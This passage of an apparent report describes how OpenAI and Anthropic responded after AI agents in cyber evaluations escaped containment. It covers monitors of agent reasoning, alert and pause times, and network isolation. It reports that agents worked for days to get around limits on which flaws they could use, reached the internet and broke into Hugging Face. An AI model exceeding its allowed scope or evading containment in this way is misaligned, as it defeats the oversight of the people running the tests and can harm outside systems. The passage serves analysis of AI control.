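OpenAI first removed the shared software service from the affected research environment. It is now barring high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems, and putting them behind two independent layers of network isolation. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

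OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its detection methods, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. An independent team could test the monitor on escape attempts that its designers haven't seen.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It said it would expand continuous monitoring of transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also suggested that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

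The OpenAI case is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Its agents had been told to use only one specified flaw in each target, and many worked for days to get around that limit. OpenAI is therefore changing how it trains models as well as how it contains them. It concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article. The researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.
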